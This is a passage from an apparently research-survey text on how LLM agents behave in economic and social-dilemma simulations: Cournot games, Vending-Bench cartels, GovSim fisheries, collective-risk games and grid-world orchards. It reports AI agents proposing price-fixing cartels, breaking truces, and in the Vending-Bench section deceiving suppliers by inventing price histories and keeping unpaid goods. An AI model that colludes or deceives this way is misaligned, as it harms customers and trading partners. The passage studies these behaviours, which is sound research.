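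When the agents received the three best-matching businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare. They did less well when they had to search for businesses themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 also lowered consumer welfare, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

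All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. They think the bias helps to explain why longer lists led to worse outcomes, since an agent that contacts unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first. The bias would also reward businesses for answering quickly instead of improving their food or lowering their prices. Customers can lose out even when their agents are trying to serve them, so a low score in such a market is weak evidence of selfishness.

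Consumer welfare leaves out businesses' gains and losses, so a price cut raises the score even though it only moves money from a restaurant to its customer. The measure is sensible for judging a shopping agent, but it would be misleading for judging how well the whole market works.

### When cooperation among sellers harms buyers

In a Cournot game, several firms each decide how much to produce without knowing what the others will choose. The more they produce in total, the lower the price that all of them receive. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, use a version that one can read as two firms with no production costs, selling at a price of 15 minus their total output. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y then earns

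x(15 − x − y).

Its best response is to produce (15 − y) / 2, so in equilibrium both firms produce 5. Their combined profit would be highest if each produced 3.75, for a total of 7.5. If one firm produces 3.75 and the other produces 5, the first earns 23.44 and the second 31.25. Each earns 28.13 if both produce 3.75 and 25 if both produce 5, so the choice between these two quantities is a prisoner's dilemma in which producing 3.75 counts as cooperation.

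The buyers do not appear in that dilemma. If the price formula reflects what they are willing to pay, their surplus (the most they would have paid minus what they do pay) is half the square of total output:

| | Both firms produce 5 | Both firms produce 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 7.50 |
| Firms' combined profit | 50 | 56.25 |
| Buyers' surplus | 50 | 28.13 |
| Total | 100 | 84.38 |

When the firms cooperate, they gain 6.25 and the buyers lose almost 22. Some of that loss is money that buyers now pay to the firms, and the rest comes from sales that no longer take place. Yao and colleagues call the outcome with the higher price the social optimum because they add up only the players' payoffs. Their formula also fits two buyers whose purchases push up a price, in which case the supplier loses when the buyers cooperate.

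The researchers ran their games with Google's Gemini Pro under several prompts. Agents told to maximise profit in the current round and ignore the future settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise total profit over all rounds changed their choices only slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

Another prompt, for a game about sharing network capacity, gave the agents much more guidance. In this game, each user bids for capacity, pays the bid and receives a share in proportion to it. The prompt explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. It then told the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents did reach low bids, but this mainly shows that they could carry out a strategy described in the prompt.

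Here, too, the benefit came at the expense of an outsider, the network operator. The two users each valued the full capacity at 2, so together they got 2 from it however they divided it. In equilibrium each bids 0.5, so the operator receives 1 and the users have a combined gain of 1. If both bid 0.1, the operator receives 0.2 and the users gain 1.8. The lower bids move 0.8 from the operator to the users without increasing the total.

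In the Cournot game that Yao and colleagues describe round by round, both agents began with an output of 5. One cut this to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and both produced 3.75 by the fifth. It is unclear whether these agents had received advice like the network prompt's. When the researchers made the opponent raise its output to 5.625, the agent responded by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut back. Near the end of another game, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine and to its best response in round ten.

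Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation largely to a concern for fairness, which they find in the agents' written reasoning. They model each agent as maximising its own profit plus θ times the other's profit, minus a penalty, with weight γ, for producing a different amount from the other. With no penalty, an agent that produces x against a rival's y has

θ = (15 − 2x − y) / y.

This gives 0 when both produce 5 and 1 when both produce 3.75. But the researchers cannot determine both weights from one quantity per round, so they have to fix one before estimating the other. The agents' behavior also fits a simpler explanation, that they cooperated to increase their own later profits. A selfish player with a rival who reciprocates would cooperate early on, retaliate against a defection and defect in the last round. In the reasoning the paper prints from the network game, an agent keeps its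 bid low because its own profit has risen from 0.50 to 0.566 and could reach 0.90.

Some of the results are harder to explain by self-interest alone. With more than two players, the agents stopped cooperating and behaved erratically when they could see only the sum of everyone's choices, although that sum is all they need to work out their own profit. They may have been comparing themselves with each rival, or they may no longer have been able to tell whom to retaliate against. Cooperation also broke down when one player had much more to gain from each unit than the other.

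### Price fixing in simulated businesses

The agents in the Cournot game could coordinate only through the quantities they chose, but agents that can write to each other may propose a cartel. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, sellers in simulated auctions suggested minimum prices to one another and proposed taking turns. DeepSeek R1, for example, proposed that nobody ask less than 66 for goods that cost 65, and told the others not to undercut.

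The company Andon Labs tests price competition over a much longer period in *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and answer complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. This is one of the few market tests with a changing state, because stock, cash and prices carry over from day to day.

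Several Claude models have formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations. Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its competitors and raised bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer cartels from the later model. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this does not fully explain the gap. Relative to its total number of emails, it sent more than twice as many about coordination as Opus 4.8 did.

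A later test put Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 (a bottle cost $1.50 wholesale). After the others agreed, it set its own price at $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the lower price. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty.

A seller can profit by breaking an agreement to fix prices. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the bottles. A seller that undercuts the others by one cent and attracts every customer earns 64 cents a bottle on all of them, almost three times as much. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi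 K3 broke one. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

Breaking so many agreements would count against Opus 5 in a test of cooperation. But the vending machines' customers would have been worse off if it had kept its word to the other sellers, because a cartel keeps prices higher.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the newest Arena games, none of the three models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A test for collusion alone would have missed this behavior. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with about $8,000 for each of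 the others.

Collusion has not steadily increased or decreased from one Claude model to the next, and the number of games and the opponents also changed between tests. The models had the goal of making as much money as possible, and according to Inc. Russia, those in the Opus 5 test knew they were in a simulation. The researchers regarded that test's results more as individual observations than as a reliable ranking. The tests do show that models can propose, join and betray cartels without a prompt that describes the strategy. This is stronger evidence of a tendency to collude than the network game provides.

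### Whose welfare a cooperation score should count

On CoopEval's scale, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation, the two Cournot firms would score 1 for colluding. If the score also included the buyers' gains, 0 would stand for the equilibrium total of 100 and 1 for the highest possible total of 112.5, reached when the firms produce until the price falls to zero. The same collusion, which yields a total of 84.38, would then score (84.38 − 100) / (112.5 − 100), or about −1.25.

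A cartel is good evidence that agents can sustain cooperation. But a score meant to show whether their cooperation is desirable should include everyone the outcome affects. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game this makes no difference, because the players are the only people in the game. In a market it means counting customers and suppliers as well as the firms the agents represent.

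Researchers should report separate figures for the agent's user, the other party to the deal and outsiders, because a single total would hide one-sided terms like those Haiku's users received in Project Deal. Users also have a legitimate interest in how much of the surplus their agent wins for them.

Whether holding back helps outsiders also depends on the state of the resource. When two factories agree to produce less, their customers pay more and get nothing in return. Customers of two fishing crews that agree to catch less from a shrinking stock may also pay more this year, but they will still have fish to buy next year.

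## Shared-pool games: fishing grounds and collective risk

Fishing crews that agree to limit their catch have to decide how much each may take, and the right amount changes with the stock. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLM agents could manage this. In their simulation, GovSim, several copies of one model share a resource that grows back. The models they used are now old, but later studies still build on the design.

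### One month at the lake

In GovSim's fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone caught and can discuss it. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The group can catch half the stock each month without shrinking it, because the remaining half grows back to the original level. From a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent.

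Suppose one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake and the other four take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80. To refill the lake, the group must leave 50 tons in the water the next month, so it can take only 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the overfisher catches 26 tons and the others 16 each, compared with 20 each if nobody had overfished. The overfisher gains 6 tons, while the others lose a total of 16. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty, and each ends up with 20 tons instead of the 120 that a year of careful fishing would bring.

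Unlike the pasture described earlier, the lake can recover from moderate damage, but only if the agents notice the lower stock and catch fewer fish.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote two versions with the same arithmetic, one about a shared pasture and one about a river that factories pollute. Across the three versions, GPT-4o sustained the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight other models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5, never did. With most of these eight, the agents used up the resource in the first month, before they had spoken to each other.

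Even the best groups were vulnerable to a selfish newcomer. When an agent that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%.

### Knowing how much is too much

Many of these failures look like poor planning. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a catch on its own, and no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test correlated closely with how long each model's groups survived (R² = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This fits the earlier worry that agents can ruin a fishery because they misjudge the stock, but it does not prove that planning skill was the cause, since more capable models may do better at everything.

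Removing the discussions increased overuse by 22% among the four models that survived in more than 10% of runs. In most discussions, the agents settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Discussion is useful here even among selfish agents, because they all want fish next year and an agent that has calculated the sustainable limit can tell the others.

The researchers also tried universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a warning to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. However, the warning also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which the models had trouble working out. Testing the moral question without the number would show how much of the gain came from moral reasoning.

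*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per condition, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. It also tested new models, including OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini. Without the extra sentence, five copies of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied the lake. With it, they took 10 tons each every month for a year. For two Llama 2 models, the fishery still collapsed in the first month despite the sentence.

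Survival alone can also make a group look more successful than it was. In the replication, GPT-4o's agents kept their lake from collapsing all year, but each caught only 71 of the possible 120 tons. GPT-4-turbo's agents each caught the full 120.

### Trash and mixed groups

Curvo and colleagues then replaced the shared resource with a shared nuisance. Agents live in one house and must remove trash before it makes the house unlivable, but removing it leaves the agent who does it worse off. The game is mathematically the same as the fishing game, yet eight of eleven models succeeded in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishing game. GPT-4o-mini lasted twelve months instead of one. Agents sometimes proposed taking turns, as housemates do with chores, but they never proposed this when fishing. A low score in the fishing game is therefore partly due to the story, much as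 wording affects results in simpler games.

Groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini did worse as the share of GPT-4o-mini grew. With four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one of GPT-4o-mini, the group lasted the full year in every run. With three copies of DeepSeek-V3 and two of GPT-4o-mini, the group lasted the year in only one run in three, and with DeepSeek-V3 in the minority, the lake's fish stock collapsed almost immediately. GPT-4o-mini usually overfished in the first month and cut back once the others suggested a limit, but by then there could be too few fish left.

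The DeepSeek-V3 agents took less than usual when the stock was low, which suggests that they were responding to the state of the lake. GPT-4-turbo did worse. Although it had a perfect record without other models, groups of four copies and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the survival rates above are a poor guide to current models. Researchers still use GovSim, for instance to study self-governance in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

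### When a disaster is worth preventing

An agent in a fishing game has many reasonable courses of action, so it is hard to say exactly how far it falls short of the best one. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which this can be calculated, the collective-risk dilemma, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study climate change.

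Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees who gave what. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a single lottery wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. The state is the size of the pool, each player's remaining units and the number of rounds left.

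A player who contributes x in total keeps 40 − x if the group reaches the target, and (1 − p)(40 − x) on average if it does not. A group that reaches the target does best to contribute exactly 120, which leaves each player 20 on average. A group that misses it does best to contribute nothing, which leaves each player 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile when

20 > 40(1 − p), or p > 1/2.

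Players who contribute nothing keep 36 on average at p = 0.1 but only 4 at p = 0.9, so the disaster is not worth preventing at the lower probability.

At every risk level below certainty, it is an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because no player can raise 120 alone. When the risk p is above 1/2, splitting the 120 equally is also an equilibrium, so the game resembles a stag hunt.

The calculation changes once the players have contributed. If everyone has put in 2 in each of the first nine rounds, the pool holds 108 and each player has 22 left. If each player contributes 2 more, they each keep 20, whereas missing the target leaves each with at most 22(1 − p) on average. Contributing is then worthwhile whenever p > 1/11. Unlike in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in the last round can save what a selfish player has left.

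### Five models at eleven levels of risk

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers, mostly small or fast models that a company might run in large numbers. Each model played ten games with copies of itself at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The table gives the average contribution per agent at three of those levels. The last two columns cover all eleven levels. "Payoff lost" is the share of the highest possible expected payoff that the agents failed to earn.

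| | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | Games reaching target | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 20 | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok contributed nearly the same amount at every positive risk level. Their average contributions below and above p = 1/2 differed by at most 0.2 units. In the 2008 experiment, by contrast, half of the human groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1.

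Extreme caution could explain such steady contributions when p is above 0, since a sufficiently risk-averse player would rather have 20 for certain than a 90% chance of 40. Four of the five models also contributed at p = 0, which neither caution nor concern for the other players can explain, because there is no risk and money in the pool benefits nobody. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave nothing at p = 0 and its usual 20 at p = 0.1, so it responded to whether a risk existed but not to its size.

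Success rates don't show most of this. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Grok's groups reached it around round seven, and each agent then contributed another 13 unneeded units on average. Qwen's agents almost always contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds, but 95% of them contributed nothing in the tenth. If they had all repeated their ninth-round contribution, every game would have succeeded. They were as likely to skip the last contribution when the group needed it as when it didn't, so they seem to have been responding to the round number.

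### What a stated goal changes

The original prompt encouraged contributions by calling the pool a "climate account", saying that the group "must" reach the target, and hinting twice at an equal split. Switching to neutral wording did not reduce any model's average contribution, and four models still contributed at zero risk. The researchers then added an opening that described a paid experiment and told the agent that it cared only about its own final cash payoff.

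| | Neutral, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

This comes close to the comparison that was missing for CoopEval, between agents with and without a selfish goal. A selfish goal largely stopped Claude and Gemini from contributing when there was no risk, but at a risk of only 10% both again contributed about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk. The researchers tested just one wording of the goal and didn't test a goal of maximising the group's payoff, so some of the change may come from having any clear goal, selfish or not.

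Most of the models also understood the rules. In a repeat of the original games, Huynh and colleagues asked one agent per game whether contributing 2 every round and reaching the target earned more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. They asked in separate calls, so the answers were not part of the game. Claude was always right, Gemini was right 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. At p = 0.1, 97% of these three models' answers in rounds one and five were that contributing nothing earned more. Yet the agents that gave those answers contributed 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at p = 0.9.

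Qwen answered that contributing nothing earned more at every risk level, even at p = 0.9, but still contributed 18 units. A comprehension check before play is useful, but a model that passes it may not apply the same reasoning when it plays. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a question may prompt the model to calculate, while a request for a move triggers a default. The question also set out the two plans to compare, whereas an agent choosing a move has to come up with that comparison itself.

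### Partners who follow a script

To test whether agents respond to others, the researchers had one model play with five scripted partners. A player with three options in each of ten rounds has 59,049 possible sequences of moves, and the researchers tried every one to find the best response.

The model's best response is to contribute nothing if its partners always contribute 0 or always contribute 4. In the first case the target is unreachable, because the model has only 40 units. In the second, the partners contribute 200 in total and reach the target without help. If the partners always contribute 2, they put in 100 in total, so the model's contributions determine whether the group reaches the target. The model should then contribute 20 if p is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. The same holds for partners who copy the group's average, because under this game's rules their contributions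 always stay at 2.

Across 1,000 games, every model always contributed something. The models played optimally in 186 games, and in all of these the best response was to contribute 20 units, the amount they tended to give anyway.

That result is a little unfair to the agents, because they did not know their partners were scripted. An agent might reasonably contribute in the early rounds to encourage others or to learn what they would do. After about six rounds, however, the first two kinds of partner have settled the outcome, so no belief about them can justify further contributions. The table gives the average number of units each model contributed before and after that point.

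| | Before, partners give 0 | Before, partners give 4 | After, partners give 0 | After, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped contributing once it was pointless, while Qwen and Grok kept contributing. The prompt listed past contributions but not the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the wasted contributions.

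The phrase "without adaptation" in the paper's title goes too far, because most of the models adapted to what they could see others doing. When partners gave fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. But most of the models ignored the risk, which should have determined whether the target was worth reaching. Risk explained at most 5% of the variation, even counting its interaction with partner type, whereas it would explain half for a player who always chose the best response.

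### What self-play cannot reveal

At p = 0.9, six agents that each contribute 2 every round out of habit reach the target exactly. Six agents that work out their best response each round can do the same if they trust each other, so a researcher who saw only these games could not tell the two types apart. They behave differently when the risk is zero, or when one agent of either type plays with five partners who always contribute 4, because only the habitual agent keeps contributing. Gemini's perfect self-play above p = 1/2 came from an equal split that it also made when there was no risk.

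Self-play results also don't show how a group will perform when one member is a different model. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games with groups of six, combining every pair of models at three risk levels. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups always reached it. If five agents contribute exactly 20 each and the sixth skips the last round, the total is 118, which is 2 short of the target, and everyone faces the lottery. When the pool stood at 108 before the last round, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini in 0.1%.

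Groups of Claude or Grok agents that included one Qwen agent still reached the target in all 30 games, because the Claude and Grok agents contributed more than they needed to. A single Grok agent helped five Qwen agents reach the target in 25 of 30 games. Extra contributions that look wasteful in self-play can therefore protect a group against unreliable partners. They also invite free-riding; for example, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok agents.

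GovSim's main results also may not show whether an agent would reduce its catch when fish become scarce. An agent that always catches 10 tons keeps a full lake healthy when it fishes with copies of itself, so it may never face a stock low enough to require a smaller catch.

### Who survives in populations of 6 and 30

Within any one group, the player who contributes less ends up with more on average (unless disaster is certain), because all six share the same pool and the same lottery. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to simulate what happens if agents copy more successful ones. In each step, one agent compares itself with another and adopts the other's model with probability

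1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where d is how much more the other agent earns. Occasionally a new model enters and either takes over or disappears, and the researchers calculate how often each model holds the whole population in the long run.

In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, and selection favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute least. At p = 0.9, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30, where members play in random groups of six, selection still favoured Qwen at low risk but favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

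A single failed game shows why population size matters. Suppose five Gemini agents contribute 20 each and one Qwen agent contributes 18, with p = 0.9. The group misses the target, so Qwen earns 2.2 on average and each Gemini agent earns 2. Qwen would have earned 20 by contributing 2 more, but it still earns more than everyone else in its group. The payoff difference is d = 0.2, so a Gemini agent that compares itself with Qwen switches about 55% of the time. In a population of 30, most Gemini agents play without Qwen and keep 20, far more than Qwen earns.

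The change occurred at a population of only seven or eight. CoopEval's replicator dynamics cannot show this effect because they track each model's share of a population without a fixed size. However, the winners changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models, so the results are stronger evidence that population size matters than that Gemini or Qwen would win elsewhere.

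### A contest in open-ended language

Huynh and colleagues could calculate best responses because their players had only three possible moves per round. The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference allowed more realistic interaction but lost that precision. Concordia is a simulation framework in which agents describe their actions in ordinary language and another language model determines what happens next. Tewolde and colleagues describe the contest's tasks as language-based social dilemmas. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) uses the framework to study how well agents generalise across situations where interests partly conflict.

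An agent in such a setting can propose a compromise that the designers never thought of, or make a promise vague enough to get out of later, neither of which is possible in a game with three permitted contributions. But researchers can't list everything the agent might have said, so they don't know the best result it could have achieved and have to judge it by the results it gets with particular partners.

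## Grid worlds with hidden rules and changing resources

Grid worlds give researchers the exact scores that Concordia lacks, but they are still demanding. An agent must navigate a map it sees only in part and act hundreds of times while a resource grows or runs down. Two grid-world games, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, are standard examples of sequential social dilemmas, in which agents cooperate through a series of actions over time. Hughes and colleagues used early versions of both. The games later became part of Melting Pot, a collection that tests how agents cope with unfamiliar social situations, as *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) explains.

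### The river and the orchard

In both games, an agent earns a point for each apple it walks onto. In most games of *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an agent sees an 11-by-11-cell window that turns with it. The window covers nine rows ahead, one behind and five columns to either side. The agent can step in any of four directions, turn, or fire a beam.

In Clean Up, apples grow in an orchard only while a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. In the version that Hughes and colleagues used, each step has a 50% chance of adding a cell of waste to the river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river, which is roughly the level at the start of the game. An agent has to walk to the river, clear waste with a cleaning beam, and walk back to an orchard where the others may have eaten everything. Each agent does better by staying in the orchard while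 another cleans, but if none of them cleans, the apples stop growing.

Commons Harvest has no river. Whether an empty cell grows a new apple depends on how many apples still hang within two steps of it:

| Apples nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of regrowth per step | 0 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Average wait in steps | never regrows | 200 | 50 | 20 |

In Commons Harvest, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains a point but destroys the patch permanently. Leaving the apple helps the patch recover, but a neighbour can still eat it. Agents therefore cooperate by holding back, rather than by doing work that earns no direct reward, as they do in Clean Up.

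### An early test with GPT-4

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) tests LLM agents in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reading the map when it was presented as a grid of symbols, so the researchers wrote a program that described each nearby object in words and gave its coordinates. The agents chose high-level actions, such as going to a position or immobilising another player, and the software controlled their movement. GPT-4 picked the actions, and GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection.

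Three agents shared six apple trees, and the researchers ran ten simulations for each set of instructions. Groups with no assigned personality earned the most, groups told to be selfish came next, and groups told to be cooperative earned the least. The cooperative agents seldom fired at others, although firing was the only way to stop another agent from stripping a tree. The instructions hardly changed how often agents moved towards the last apple on a tree when that apple was the nearest. The agents had the information that an empty tree would never recover, but the instruction to be cooperative seems to have led them to be polite to each other more than to spare the trees.

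In a harder version with a single tree, the cooperative groups kept it alive slightly longer but earned no more. The agents used information about each other when they had it. When Mosquera and colleagues told a group that one member, Pedro, was entirely selfish, the other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him.

### Hidden rules and five attempts

Both language models are now old, and both games have fixed rules that a newer model may have read about. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster set of environments for training agents, includes the same two games. It measures cooperation separately from reward by counting cleaned river tiles and apples left on the map. *OpenSocialJax*, published in October 2026, builds on *SocialJax* and adds hidden rules that change between episodes.

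In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents have to turn dark waste into medium and medium into light before they can clear it. Each job requires a tool, which an agent makes by picking up two base tools in the right order. The four base tools form 16 ordered pairs, but only seven pairs make a working tool. One of these tools lightens dark waste, another lightens medium waste, and the other five each clear light waste of a single colour. There are 16 × 15 × … × 10 = 57,657,600 ways to assign the seven tools to the 16 pairs, and the agents have to find the right pairs by trying them.

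In OpenHarvest, apples of five colours ripen through three stages and then rot. A hidden rule for each colour determines which stage is worth 1 point and which are worth 0.5 and 0.25. Another determines which stage allows the quickest regrowth. The most valuable apple to eat now may therefore be the slowest to grow back.

The prompt does state the facts that create each dilemma. Agents read that apples need a clean river to grow, and that a patch with no apples left produces no more for the rest of the trial. They also read that only the apples they eat themselves count towards their score, so the selfish goal comes from the instructions, as it did in CoopEval.

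Guo and colleagues tested eight models, mostly in teams of five copies. An episode has five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map resets after each trial, but its layout and hidden rules stay the same throughout the episode. Each model played three episodes of each game. The agents cannot talk or see one another's scores.

At every step, software around the model (the harness) sends each agent its current view, its available actions and a record of the rules it has discovered. The agent replies with one action and can make one change to its notes. After each trial, it condenses those notes into a short list of lessons and plans. Only that list, the record of discovered rules and a summary of each past trial carry over to the next trial.

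### Fewer agents clean the river

The agents learned quickly from their first attempt at OpenCleanup. The next table compares the first trial with the average of the later four:

| Model | Step of first cleared waste | Step of first apple eaten | Cells cleared or lightened in first 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 → 16 | 157 → 47 | 7 → 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 58 → 11 | 145 → 74 | 6 → 18 |
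| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60 → 40 | 299 → 188 | 6 → 10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 324 → 63 | 390 → 257 | 0 → 8 |

Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. Several then gradually earned less again, even though they still had the recipes.

To see who did the work, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²),

where each s is one agent's share of all the waste cells that the team cleared. If all five agents clear 20%, the result is 1 / (5 × 0.04) = 5. If one agent clears everything, it is 1. If the shares are 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0%, the squares add up to 0.42 and the result is about 2.4, because one agent does most of the work even though four take part.

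This number fell over the five trials for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning the recipes. But a fall can also come from a sensible division of labour, and the measure credits only the agent that finally clears a cell. In one trial, a GPT-6 Sol agent saw one teammate clear 12 cells, another lighten 11 and a third lighten 4. The effective number is 1 if only clearing counts and about 2.6 if lightening counts too.

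The total amount of cleaning helps distinguish specialisation from free-riding. Between the second and fifth trials, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at about the same rate and their returns stayed steady or rose, which suggests specialisation. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which suggests free-riding.

The agents' notes are consistent with this. After the second trial of one episode, a GPT-6 Luna agent wrote that it had eaten 39 apples without firing or entering the river. In the same trial, a teammate cleared 49 cells and ate nothing.

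### Every team strips the orchard

No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial of OpenHarvest. Most models stripped the orchard early in every trial and earned only a little more than a scripted agent that eats apples as fast as it can. Claude's teams kept theirs productive for much longer, though their orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones.

The teams failed because they exhausted the orchard long before the end of the trial. Even a perfectly cooperative team would eat all the apples near the end, since the trees are full again at the start of each trial and apples left at step 400 are worth nothing.

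The models' earnings also depended on how well they used what they had learned about ripeness. The last column below is an estimate, obtained by dividing each agent's average points by its points per apple:

| Model | Payoffs known | Apples eaten at best stage | Points per apple | Points per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
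| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 | 13.8 |

DeepSeek's agents knew as many of the payoffs as Claude's but ate most of their apples too soon. If they had earned 0.84 points per apple, as Claude's did, their 14.4 apples would have given them about 12.1 points, closing most of the gap to Claude's 13.5. Claude's lead therefore came more from timing than from a larger harvest. Waiting for an apple to reach its best stage also leaves it unpicked for longer, which helps the patch even if the agent cares only about its own score. So the longer life of Claude's orchards is weaker evidence of concern for the group than it first appears.

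### One cooperator among five

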